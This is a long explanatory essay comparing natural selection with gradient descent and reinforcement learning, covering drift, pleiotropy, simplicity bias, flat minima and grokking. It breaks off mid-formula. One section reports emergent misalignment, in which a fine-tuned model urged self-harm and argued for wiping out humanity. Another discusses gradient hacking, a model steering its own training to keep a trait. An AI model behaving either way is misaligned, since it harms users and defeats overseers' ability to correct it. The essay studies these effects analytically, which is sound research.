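The bits in a genome are just as unequal in their effects. The DNA codon for the amino acid tyrosine can end in either of two bases, so swapping one for the other leaves the protein unchanged, but a different single-base change can kill an embryo.

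Ord expects the shortage of bits in RL to limit how broadly models learn more than how deeply they learn the tasks that developers choose. The 13-number experiment fits this view, since its 208 bits were enough to improve mathematical reasoning across six tests but could store at most 31 random two-digit codes.

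## Finding the traits that each process cannot act on

A process can take in a lot of information and still have no influence on a particular trait. Its influence depends on whether varying the trait changes the measured score, which is reproductive success for evolution and the loss for SGD, and whether that change can be traced to something the update rule can alter. SGD needs a weight with a nonzero gradient, and natural selection needs a heritable difference between organisms.

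A trait can pass the first question and fail the second. Take the earlier two-weight network, which multiplies its input by each weight in turn, and set both weights to zero. With an input of 2 and a desired output of 3, the network outputs 0 and the loss is 9. The factor by which the network multiplies its input plainly matters to the loss. But the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both slopes are zero and SGD never moves. Batch noise doesn't help, because every example gives the same zero slopes. A mutation that raised both weights to 0.1 would lower the loss to about 8.88, and selection could keep it. (This is one reason why engineers start networks from random weights.)

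### Weights that receive no gradient

A language model first looks up each token's input embedding, which is a row of numbers in a table. If a token never appears in the training text, its row is never used, so no change to the row could alter the loss. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) traces what happened to such rows in OLMoE, a language model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens.

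These rows had a gradient of exactly zero at every step, but they still changed because of weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step. Weight decay removed only 0.004 per cent per step at the highest learning rate, but over the whole run it shrank the rows by a factor of more than 100 billion. Nearly all of the 251 affected rows ended up with a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², while rows for tokens that occurred in a sample of the training text had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses this shrinkage to detect tokens that a model has hardly trained on.

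The same missing token also has an output embedding, which the model uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. Any probability the model assigns to a token that never comes raises the loss, so the output row receives a gradient at every step. In models that use one row for both input and output, this gradient keeps the row from shrinking to zero.

Without weight decay, a weight that gets no gradient keeps its random initial value. A circuit that responds only to a phrase missing from the training data also stays unchanged, but only if no other computation uses its weights. Otherwise, the gradients from other computations change the circuit too.

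### Choices that have no slope

Gradient descent cannot change the number of layers in a network, because a network can have 24 layers or 25 but not 24.001, so the loss has no slope with respect to that number. It cannot change the learning rate either. The learning rate varies continuously, but it is applied between steps and is not part of the computation that backpropagation differentiates. The same is true of the rest of the learning rule. All of these stay as the developers set them during a run, and only an outer loop that compares many runs can select among alternatives.

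A language model's choice of words is also discrete. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the reward for that word doesn't change either. But the change does alter the word's probability, and policy-gradient methods use this. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y) and earns reward R(y), the slope of the expected reward is the average of

R(y) × (slope of log p(y)).

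The method requires only the probability to have a slope, so it works even when the reward jumps from one value to another, as *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) points out.

### A score that joins two answers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) chose to study how well a model can tell which questions it can answer, a trait they considered unsuitable for gradient methods. They put each factual question to the model in two separate conversations. In one, the model answered the question, and in the other, it said only whether it knew the answer. It earned one point for a correct answer and another if its yes or no matched whether the answer was correct.

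The researchers argue that backpropagation cannot compute a gradient across two independent conversations, so they used evolution strategies. In each of 750 generations, they scored 32 randomly altered copies of the model on 256 samples.

The main measure, d′, compares how often a model answers yes to questions it gets right with how often it answers yes to questions it gets wrong. A model that answers yes equally often to both kinds scores zero, and one that answers yes to 69 per cent of the first kind and 31 per cent of the second scores about 1. Training raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 0.29 to 1.02 in one with 3 billion.

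A policy gradient can train this trait too. The probability of a particular pair of answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Software can therefore compute one slope in each conversation, add the two and multiply by the joint reward. Suppose that for some question the model answers correctly with probability c and says yes with probability q. Its expected reward is

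c + cq + (1 − c)(1 − q).

The slope with respect to q is 2c − 1, which favours yes if the model is right more than half the time and no if it isn't. The slope with respect to c is 2q, which is never negative, so the model never gains by answering wrongly. Without the point for correctness, that slope would be 2q − 1, and a model that usually said no would gain from wrong answers. Park and colleagues ran into this problem when they rewarded only the match. Their model answered "I don't know" to every question until they lowered the learning rate.

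Their own comparison also shows that a policy gradient can train the trait. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, raised d′ to 0.70 in the smaller model and 0.87 in the larger. Evolution strategies did better, and for the smaller model needed less than a quarter of the computation. They also raised the larger model's accuracy from 36 to 51 per cent, while GRPO left it at 35. The GRPO runs used only one learning rate and groups of four answers, so more tuning might narrow the gap. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) likewise uses reinforcement learning with a single reward for correctness and stated confidence, although there the model gives its answer and confidence in the same output.

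### What natural selection cannot reach

Some changes to DNA have no effect on fitness, and others have effects too small to overcome drift. Selection can't act on either, but the sites where they occur still change over time. In the earlier population, a new neutral mutation had a one in 20,000 chance of fixation, but mutation can occur in any of the 20,000 copies of the gene. These two numbers cancel, so neutral mutations reach fixation at the rate at which a single copy mutates, whatever the size of the population. A gene that no longer affects fitness therefore gradually accumulates errors. The closest equivalent in SGD is the shrinking of unused embeddings, although weight decay pushes all their weights towards zero, whereas mutation doesn't move a gene towards any particular sequence.

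Selection also weakens with age. A variant that kills all its carriers before the last 5 per cent of their expected offspring are born has a selection coefficient of about −0.05. If it kills them after their last child, the coefficient is zero, unless older individuals help their relatives to survive. A grandmother who feeds her grandchildren still affects how many copies of her genes reach later generations.

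Evolution cannot act directly on learned skills, because they are not inherited genetically. Learning to hunt well may greatly improve an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing, but it changes the animal's brain and not the DNA in its eggs or sperm. The offspring have to learn again, and selection can only favour genes that make the learning easier. In SGD, each step stores what it learns in the weights, and the next step starts from those weights. However, what a model learns from text in its input is lost when that text is removed, unless someone trains the model on it.

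Natural selection acts on the outcome of a whole life, including the effects of development and learning. It can therefore favour one way of learning over another without a gradient connecting the learning rule to the result. Shen (2025), in *Gradient Descent Emerges via Natural Selection*, simulated this with a program that evolved mathematical formulas and used them in place of the gradient to train neural networks. The surviving formulas closely approximated the real gradient calculation. This is good evidence that selection can find such a rule when the necessary mathematical operations are already available, but much weaker evidence that brains evolved one. An SGD run could not have found such a rule, because it adjusts only the weights, and its learning rule isn't one of them.

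### Traits that change because others do

A trait that selection can't act on may still change. In genetic hitchhiking, a variant spreads because it sits near a beneficial one on the same chromosome. Recombination can separate the two, but it needs time. The earlier mutation with s = 0.01 took about 1,060 generations to reach fixation. Human chromosomes recombine at a rate of roughly one in 100 million per base per generation. Recombination separates the variants only when the partner chromosome lacks the beneficial one, which is true about half the time, averaged over the mutation's spread. A variant 10,000 bases away therefore has only about a 5 per cent chance of being separated, while one a million bases away is almost certain to be. In an asexual population, the entire genome spreads with the beneficial variant.

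Plain SGD has no hitchhiking, because backpropagation computes a separate slope for each weight. A weight with no effect on the loss does not change, even if its neighbours change a lot. Hitchhiking does occur in evolution strategies, because each random perturbation alters every weight but receives a single score. Park and colleagues found that the largest 10 per cent of the weight changes in their smaller model produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and that the smallest half added almost nothing. Hitchhiking would produce this pattern, but small changes might also do little because they are small.

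Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, is harder to escape, because recombination can't separate the effects of a single change in the DNA. A variant that adds 2 per cent to fertility in youth and causes a fatal disease at 80 can spread almost as if the disease did not exist. Biologists explain part of ageing this way.

Networks have a close counterpart, because the same weight can serve many behaviours. Suppose a training task gives two weights slopes of 2 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD lowers them by 0.02 and 0.01. If the loss on some untrained behaviour has slopes of 1 and 0, that loss falls by 0.02 as well. With slopes of 1 and −2, the two effects cancel and it stays the same. In general, for a small step, the change in the untrained loss is

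−η(g · h),

where η is the learning rate, g and h are the two gradients, and the dot means multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. A correlated response in Lande's equation depends instead on how traits vary together within a population.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

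The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

The training loss measured only the code, so the model's answers about humanity did not affect it. Fine-tuning therefore neither rewarded those answers nor kept them as they were. This explains why the answers could change, but not why they changed for the worse.

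The main explanation in 2026 concerns the characters, or personas, that a model can imitate. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns many such characters from its training text, and later training shifts which of them it plays. A person who secretly adds security flaws to someone's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training a model on such code strengthens a malicious character, which then also appears in its answers on other subjects. Writing the same code does not suggest malice when the user has asked for it for a security course.

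Experiments on models' internal features support this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and pushes the model towards misalignment when researchers strengthen it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened one such feature at a time in four open models and obtained misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

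Nadaf compared the persona account with one much closer to pleiotropy, in which the changes that serve the narrow task happen to alter other behaviour too. In a model with 14 billion weights, Nadaf located a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking these directions while the model trained on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas blocking random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the block may have prevented it from playing any bad character, or from learning the task at all. The contrast with the security course also didn't reappear in this model. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on ordinary flawed code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the educational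 version.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Questions closer to the data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Instructing a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern. Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by about half on average.

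These results are strong evidence against a complete change of character, because such a change should appear however far a question is from the training data. They are weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a character that some questions bring out more than others. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

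Under either explanation, one change affects many behaviours, as in pleiotropy. The original result differs from pleiotropy because the side effects of learning the same code depended on the request that came with it. The formula for the untrained loss allows for this, since a different request produces a different gradient g. A mutation's side effects can also vary with the environment, but they do not depend on why selection favoured it.

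### Genes that cheat meiosis

Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of a parent's two copies of a gene an equal chance of reaching a given offspring. Some variants reach more than half of the offspring, an effect called meiotic drive. In mice, for example, a block of genes called the t haplotype disables sperm that lack it.

Suppose a variant reaches 90 per cent of a carrier's offspring instead of 50 per cent. While it is rare, its numbers multiply by 1.8 per generation if carriers reproduce normally. If it also reduces their number of offspring by 40 per cent, its numbers still multiply by 1.08, so it spreads even though it harms every carrier. Selection among copies of the gene works against selection among organisms. Recombination limits such conflicts by breaking up groups of genes that together bias inheritance in their own favour. The t haplotype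 is largely protected from this because parts of its chromosome are reversed, which prevents recombination with the normal version.

A weight has no rival copies, so it cannot do well by a separate measure while the network does badly. A single training run therefore has no counterpart to the conflict that meiotic drive creates between a gene and the organism carrying it.

Some AI safety researchers nevertheless compare meiotic drive with gradient hacking, the hypothetical case where a model, or part of one, influences its own training so that some trait survives. In both, a part persists for reasons other than its contribution to the whole. But a driving gene needs only to leave more copies of itself, whereas a circuit could protect itself only through its effect on the loss or the training data. A circuit may resist change because any small alteration would raise the loss, but that is equally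 true of ordinary useful circuits. Meiotic drive is good evidence that conflict arises among parts that replicate, but it gives little reason to expect conflict among circuits, which don't replicate.

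## Predicting which of several equally good solutions is reached

The two-weight network from the first section fits its training example whenever its weights multiply to 1.5. Weights of 1.5 and 1 do this, and so do 15 and 0.1. The loss is zero in both cases, so it doesn't determine which solution SGD reaches. If the weights start at 0.5 and 1 and SGD takes small steps, they end near 1.08 and 1.39, because the downhill path from that starting point meets the curve of solutions there.

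These solutions all compute the same function, but in a larger network, settings that fit the training data equally well may give different answers to new inputs. Researchers call success on new inputs generalisation. Genomes of equal fitness can likewise produce different bodies. The solution that either process reaches depends partly on how many settings or genomes produce it and how well it withstands disturbance. In a network, it also depends on which circuits grow fastest.

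### Simple outcomes arise in more ways

Symmetry is far more common in biology than it would be if every possible form were equally likely. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the example of monkeys typing at random. On a keyboard with 50 keys, the chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits is one in 50¹⁰⁰⁰. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, however, a 21-character program can print "01" five hundred times, and the chance of typing it is one in 50²¹. Random programs therefore produce regular outputs far more often than irregular ones of the same length.

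A genome is also a set of instructions, and mutations change the instructions at random. A symmetric protein complex can use the same binding site repeatedly, so fewer letters of the genome have to be right and more genomes produce it. Johnston and colleagues use a general upper limit on the probability that a random genome produces outcome p:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b).

K(p) is the approximate length of the shortest description of the outcome, while a and b are constants that depend on the system.

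Simulations of square tiles that stick together into larger shapes show how this bias can affect evolution. Every shape made of 16 tiles had the same maximum fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and the 17 most symmetric make up about a millionth of them. Yet these 17 accounted for about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations.

This happens because common variants arrive first. Selection can't explain it, because the shapes were equally fit. The simulated populations had 100 members and 0.1 mutations per genome, or about ten new mutations per generation. If one mutation in 1,000 produces a simple shape and one in a million produces a complex one, the simple shape appears about every 100 generations and the complex one about every 100,000. The population will usually have settled on the simple shape long before the complex one appears, and this can happen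 even if the complex shape is fitter.

Natural molecules show a similar pattern. RNA molecules of 30 bases can fold into about 3 million structures, but a database of functional RNA contains only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. How often a structure appears in the database correlates with how often random sequences fold into it, with a coefficient of 0.71, or 0.92 for a coarser description of molecules with 100 bases. These correlations are stronger evidence than the symmetry of protein complexes, since a symmetric complex might also be more stable or more useful.

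The argument applies to new variation. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes affect slightly, because a population already contains plenty of variation in every direction for such traits. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias towards simplicity in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-drawn figures generated from a short list of numerical genes. It warns that clear evidence will be harder to obtain from real embryos than from molecules.

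### Whether SGD samples functions by volume

The volume of a function is the share of all weight settings that compute it. Simple functions have large volumes, much as many genomes produce each simple biological shape. If SGD reached functions in proportion to their volume, it would usually find simple ones even if the algorithm itself had no bias toward simplicity.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained the same network up to a million times from different random starts to see how often it reached each solution. The network had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and each run stopped when the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. The researchers then recorded its answers to 100 new images. About 10³⁰ sets of answers were possible, but a few dozen accounted for 90 per cent of the runs.

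They compared these frequencies with the probability that random weights that fit the training images would give the same answers. Such weights are too rare to find by guessing, so they estimated the probability with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. For the common sets of answers, the frequency and the estimated probability usually agreed to within a factor of ten. SGD misclassified 1.88 per cent of the new images on average, compared with 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Other networks, data sets and variants of SGD gave broadly similar results.

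Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether a bias towards simple rules is the reason networks generalise well. They varied the strength of the bias in networks learning rules that give a yes or no for each of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs. Drawing the random initial weights from a wider range weakened the bias. When the correct rule was simple, networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on the 64 combinations left out of training.

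Even in those networks, the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. But the number of possible rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex rules were together more probable than the simple ones, and SGD could not make up for this. When the correct rule was itself very complex, all the networks did badly. The result is good evidence that a bias towards simplicity causes generalisation, at least on a task small enough to analyse completely.

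Later work has found that SGD itself contributes more to generalisation when data are scarce. In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until the network fitted a training set of up to 32 images. These networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied larger data sets, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many of the weight settings that fit the training images reach each level of accuracy on new images. The table gives their results for the smallest of three networks on handwritten digits.

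| Training images | Typical accuracy of random weights that fit | Accuracy after gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap more than halved but did not close, and in a deeper network it grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. The 2020 experiments used 10,000 images and showed almost no gap, which fits the general trend, although their networks were of a different kind.

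The network's width and depth also matter. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analysed simplified networks that multiply several matrices together to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that random weights that fit the measurements eventually generalise no better than weights chosen without using the data as the network becomes wider, but approach perfect generalisation as it becomes deeper. Gradient descent generalised well in both cases, so it must have a useful bias of its own in wide networks of this kind.

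In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think it is probably false that training real networks samples solutions exactly in proportion to their volume in parameter space. They defend a weaker claim, that the architecture makes simple functions common and the optimiser only has to sample roughly evenly from the parameter settings with low loss. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, so the simplest function that fits the data is a reasonable first guess at what SGD will find, and a better one when there is plenty of data.

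Johnston and colleagues cite the 2020 experiments as support for their account of evolution, but evolution and SGD work by different mechanisms. A population encounters common outcomes first because mutations keep producing them. SGD draws weights at random only once, at the start, and then follows gradients. Experiments found that its results agree with random sampling, but the argument about waiting times does not explain why.

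### Survival of the flattest

Outcomes that are equally easy to reach can differ in how well they tolerate small changes. On a fitness landscape, a genotype sits on a narrow peak if most mutations harm it, and on a broad, flat peak if it tolerates most of them.

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke and colleagues (2001) evolved 40 pairs of populations of small computer programs that copy themselves with errors. Each pair came from a single ancestor, with one population mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common genotype from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population. The researchers then had the two genotypes in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 cases, the faster genotype won at low rates and the slower one won at high rates.

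Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the fast genotype makes 1.5 copies for every copy of the slow one, but 80 per cent of mutations kill the fast genotype and only 30 per cent kill the slow one. With an average of U mutations per copy, the numbers of surviving copies are in the ratio

1.5e^(−0.8U) to e^(−0.3U).

The two genotypes leave equal numbers of survivors when U, the number of mutations per copy, is about 0.81. The fast genotype leaves 17 per cent more survivors at half a mutation per copy, but 9 per cent fewer at one mutation per copy. As *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues, this is still survival of the fittest. Robustness to mutation is a component of fitness, and at high mutation rates it can matter more than speed of replication.

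The effect has also appeared in neural networks that replicate. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the share of mutations that were lethal fell over time as networks evolved under a high mutation rate.

Genotypes on flat peaks do not always win, however. According to *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems*, robustness doesn't evolve if population size times mutation rate is too small, and a genotype on a flat peak still loses if it replicates much more slowly than its rival. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, simulated populations on flat peaks lost every contest but one against populations on steep peaks, even though both replicated at similar rates overall. The populations on flat peaks also contained many more parasites, which may have contributed to their defeats.

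### Sharp minima and large steps

The counterpart in SGD is a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The opposite of flatness, sharpness, is measured by the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For the solutions of the two-weight network, sharpness is 8 times the sum of the squared weights. It is 26 for weights of 1.5 and 1, and about 1,800 for weights of 15 and 0.1.

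SGD has a counterpart to the limit on genetic variance in Lande's equation. If the sharpness at a minimum exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, SGD overshoots the minimum by more at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. The loss is zero at both (1.5, 1) and (15, 0.1), but SGD can settle only at the first, because even a tiny displacement from the second will grow.

Successful training usually crosses this limit repeatedly, according to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024). In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness passed 200, the limit at that rate, at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing from one side of a valley to the other, and the loss rose. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, while the loss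 fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

The swings reduce the sharpness. At equal distances on either side of the valley, the slopes along the swing point in opposite directions and cancel. A smaller part of the gradient pushes towards lower sharpness on both sides, so its effect accumulates. This push grows with the square of the swing's size, so the sharpness falls fastest when the swings are largest.

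These experiments used the full data set at every step, so there was no batch noise. Large steps alone can therefore keep gradient descent away from sharp minima. The older explanation was that noise moves the weights out of sharp minima, and noise may still contribute. Other researchers have seen similar dynamics in training with batches, but Cohen and colleagues leave a theory of that case to future work.

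The learning rate also has to be high enough for the edge-of-stability rule to predict the final sharpness. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers with ten optimisers and learning rates from 0.0000001 to 1. At low rates, all ten optimisers produced nearly the same sharpness after adjustment for how much each one magnifies its steps. At intermediate rates, the final sharpness rose with the learning rate. The choice of optimiser made much difference only at high rates, where the sharpness followed the edge-of-stability rule and fell in inverse proportion to the learning rate.

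Populations reach flat peaks because an organism on a narrow peak leaves many damaged offspring, a disadvantage that has no equivalent in SGD. They probably seldom reach flat peaks by overshooting, since their own variation tends to flatten the peak.

### Whether flat minima generalise better

The two-weight network shows that sharpness alone can't determine generalisation, because the solution with a sharpness of 1,800 produces exactly the same output for every input as the one with a sharpness of 26. Any useful measure has to allow for such differences in scale.

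Even then, the evidence that flatter minima generalise better is mixed. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) reports that a measure of how much low-loss space surrounds a solution predicted generalisation well, both in shallow networks and in the best deep networks of the time. Kucharavy and colleagues, whose theorem relates evolutionary search to SGD, found otherwise. They trained digit classifiers to have flat or sharp minima, rescaling each layer to make the comparison fair. The networks first learned eight of the ten digits, then the other two. Those with flatter minima did no better on the new digits, and learned them no faster after adjusting for their better performance on the old ones. But they performed better when the researchers corrupted 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the input.

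Kucharavy and colleagues conclude that flatness reflects redundancy. A network that recognises a digit by several separate features can lose one and still be right, much as a robust organism can survive a damaged gene. This agrees with the results from digital organisms, where flatness brought robustness and not faster replication. However, the flat network had trained on batches of 4 with some of its units switched off at random, while the sharp ones had trained on batches of 128 with every unit active, so the experiment can't show which difference produced the redundancy. Recognising entirely new digits is also harder than the usual test, which uses new examples of familiar digits.

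Training can also typically end in small, sharp minima if there are enough of them. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that good solutions may together fill most of the available volume even when each occupies very little. It is thus reasonable to predict that training with a high learning rate will reach a flat minimum, but flatness doesn't imply good generalisation.

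### Memorising and general circuits

A single network may contain more than one way of solving its task. The clearest examples come from grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to answer new questions correctly long after it has learned its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022), after training small networks on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 when there are 12 hours. In one run, the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million steps to do the same for unseen ones.

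*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what such a network had learned. The network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by rotation. This general circuit grew steadily while a memorising circuit still supplied most of the answers, but accuracy on new questions jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

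Weight decay favours whichever circuit gives confident answers with the smallest weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use this to explain grokking in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, while a general circuit needs about the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose, for illustration, that the general circuit needs 50 units of squared weight and memorising needs 0.1 units per example. Weight decay then favours memorising when there are fewer than 500 examples and the general circuit when there are more. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that has grokked would return to memorising if training continued on a small enough data set, and they observed this.

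Grokking can occur without weight decay, as Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) showed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. Their networks first fitted the data while barely changing their internal features, and learned better features only later. Competition between solutions under weight decay is therefore a good explanation of the standard experiments, but it doesn't cover every case of delayed generalisation.

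### When circuits behave like species

In one simple case, the comparison with ecology is mathematically exact. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of two circuits, and the strength s of each circuit is the product of two equal weights. As in the two-weight network, each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight, so a circuit grows faster the stronger it already is. The growth rate of its strength is proportional to

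c × s × e,

where c is the effect of each unit of strength on the output and e is the remaining error. The factor s corresponds to reproduction, since a species with more members has more offspring. The error is like a food supply that both circuits use up.

Suppose both circuits start with a strength of 0.01, the first has twice the effect of the second, and the correct output is 1. By the time the error is gone, the second circuit has grown about sevenfold and the first about 47-fold, so the first supplies 93 per cent of the output. The second survives because both stop growing once the error is gone.

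With weight decay added, the second circuit gradually disappears. Decay keeps shrinking both circuits, so a little error always remains, and the first circuit settles at the strength where growth balances decay. This remaining error is too small to sustain the second circuit. Ecologists call this outcome competitive exclusion.

In real networks, circuits share weights, which makes the comparison with evolution looser. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied modular addition, where a network can place the numbers around a circle in many different orders, each corresponding to a frequency. If the modulus is prime, as is usual in these experiments, renumbering the inputs turns any frequency into any other, so all frequencies are equally good solutions. The networks contained traces of many frequencies at the start of training, but only a few survived.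 Frequencies with a stronger initial signal and a larger initial gradient were more likely to survive, and more frequencies survived when the network had more room to represent each number.

The word "fittest" is misleading here, because a frequency may survive because of its random start rather than because it is a better solution. Similarly, a neutral mutation can reach fixation by drift. Ding and colleagues were inspired by the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for competing species, but they fitted their data with linear equations. Linear equations allow other frequencies to make an absent one appear, whereas a species with no members can never grow in the Lotka–Volterra equations. The linear equations describe the growth curves well, but this isn't evidence that frequencies multiply as species do.

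Circuits can also help one another. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small models on labelled images of written characters. A model could label a new image through in-context learning, by finding a matching example in its input. It could also recall the label from its weights, though this worked only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the input. In-context learning appeared first, but the second strategy eventually replaced it.

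The two strategies shared parts of their circuits, and in this setting in-context learning could emerge quickly only if the strategy that eventually replaced it was also slowly developing. Similarly, one species can make a habitat suitable for another. But circuits can share weights, while species have no organisms in common, so a model of separate competitors would miss this overlap. Ecological language is safest when used to make predictions about growth rates, which researchers can test by removing one circuit and seeing how the other develops.

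### Two networks that draw the same skull

Solutions that produce identical outputs can also differ in how they are organised internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared networks trained by SGD with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that turned a position in the image into a colour. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, the site mutated the networks behind them, and other visitors could continue from the results. Nobody set a target, but over many generations these choices led to recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

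The researchers converted the evolved networks into an ordinary layered form without changing the images they produced. They then trained networks of the same form by SGD, from random weights, to reproduce those images. Each unit inside such a network has a value at every position in the image, so displaying the units as pictures shows how the final image is put together.

The evolved network that draws the skull had a clear internal structure. Changing one weight opened or closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the network trained by SGD, changing a single weight tended to distort several parts of the image. Kumar, Clune and colleagues call the SGD network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute things that belong together, such as the two halves of a symmetric face, and entangled because one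 weight affects features that should be independent.

The way the evolved networks were selected may explain the difference. Visitors saw only mutated versions of a picture, so a lineage lasted only if random changes often produced something attractive. This is more likely when one mutation alters one feature than when every mutation spoils the whole image. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* reports a related effect in simulated organisms. When genes interacted less and each affected fewer traits, mutations did less damage, and populations could stay on higher, narrower fitness peaks. SGD, by contrast, only had to match one fixed image, and the loss did not depend on whether the network's internal structure was orderly.

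However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using evolution rather than gradient descent. The evolved networks also started small and grew, people selected them without a fixed goal, and the images were ones this process had already discovered. An earlier study by Woolley and Stanley, *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), suggests that the lack of a goal was important. When they set Picbreeder images as targets for the same evolutionary algorithm, it largely failed to find them again.

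It is also uncertain how far the result extends to large models. Each SGD network learned a single picture, so nothing in its training rewarded it for treating the mouth and the eyes separately. A language model or an image generator is trained on enormous numbers of examples in which such features vary independently, and this may encourage a more orderly structure. Kumar, Clune and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same problem and that it may limit their generalisation, creativity and ability to keep learning. The small networks show that a network can produce a perfect output despite a disorderly internal structure, but they don't show how common this is in models trained on varied data.

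## Judging which behaviours reinforcement learning selects

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces varied answers, a reward scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This is the use of SGD most like natural selection, because the variants exist before they are scored. The variants are behaviours rather than copies of the network, since a single set of weights can answer the same question in many ways. The probability of each answer corresponds to a type's share of a population.

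### Why the best strategy can gain slowly

Suppose a model has three strategies for a type of task. It uses a habitual strategy 90 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.5; a better one 9 per cent of the time, for 0.6; and the best one 1 per cent of the time, for 1.0. Its mean reward is 0.45 + 0.054 + 0.01 = 0.514.

Networks usually hold such probabilities as scores, or logits. The probability of a strategy is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the strategies. After each attempt, the plain policy gradient changes the scores in proportion to the advantage, here the reward minus the mean. It multiplies the advantage by 1 − pᵢ for the strategy i that the model tried, and by −pⱼ for every other strategy j. Averaged over everything the model might try, the push on each score is

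pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

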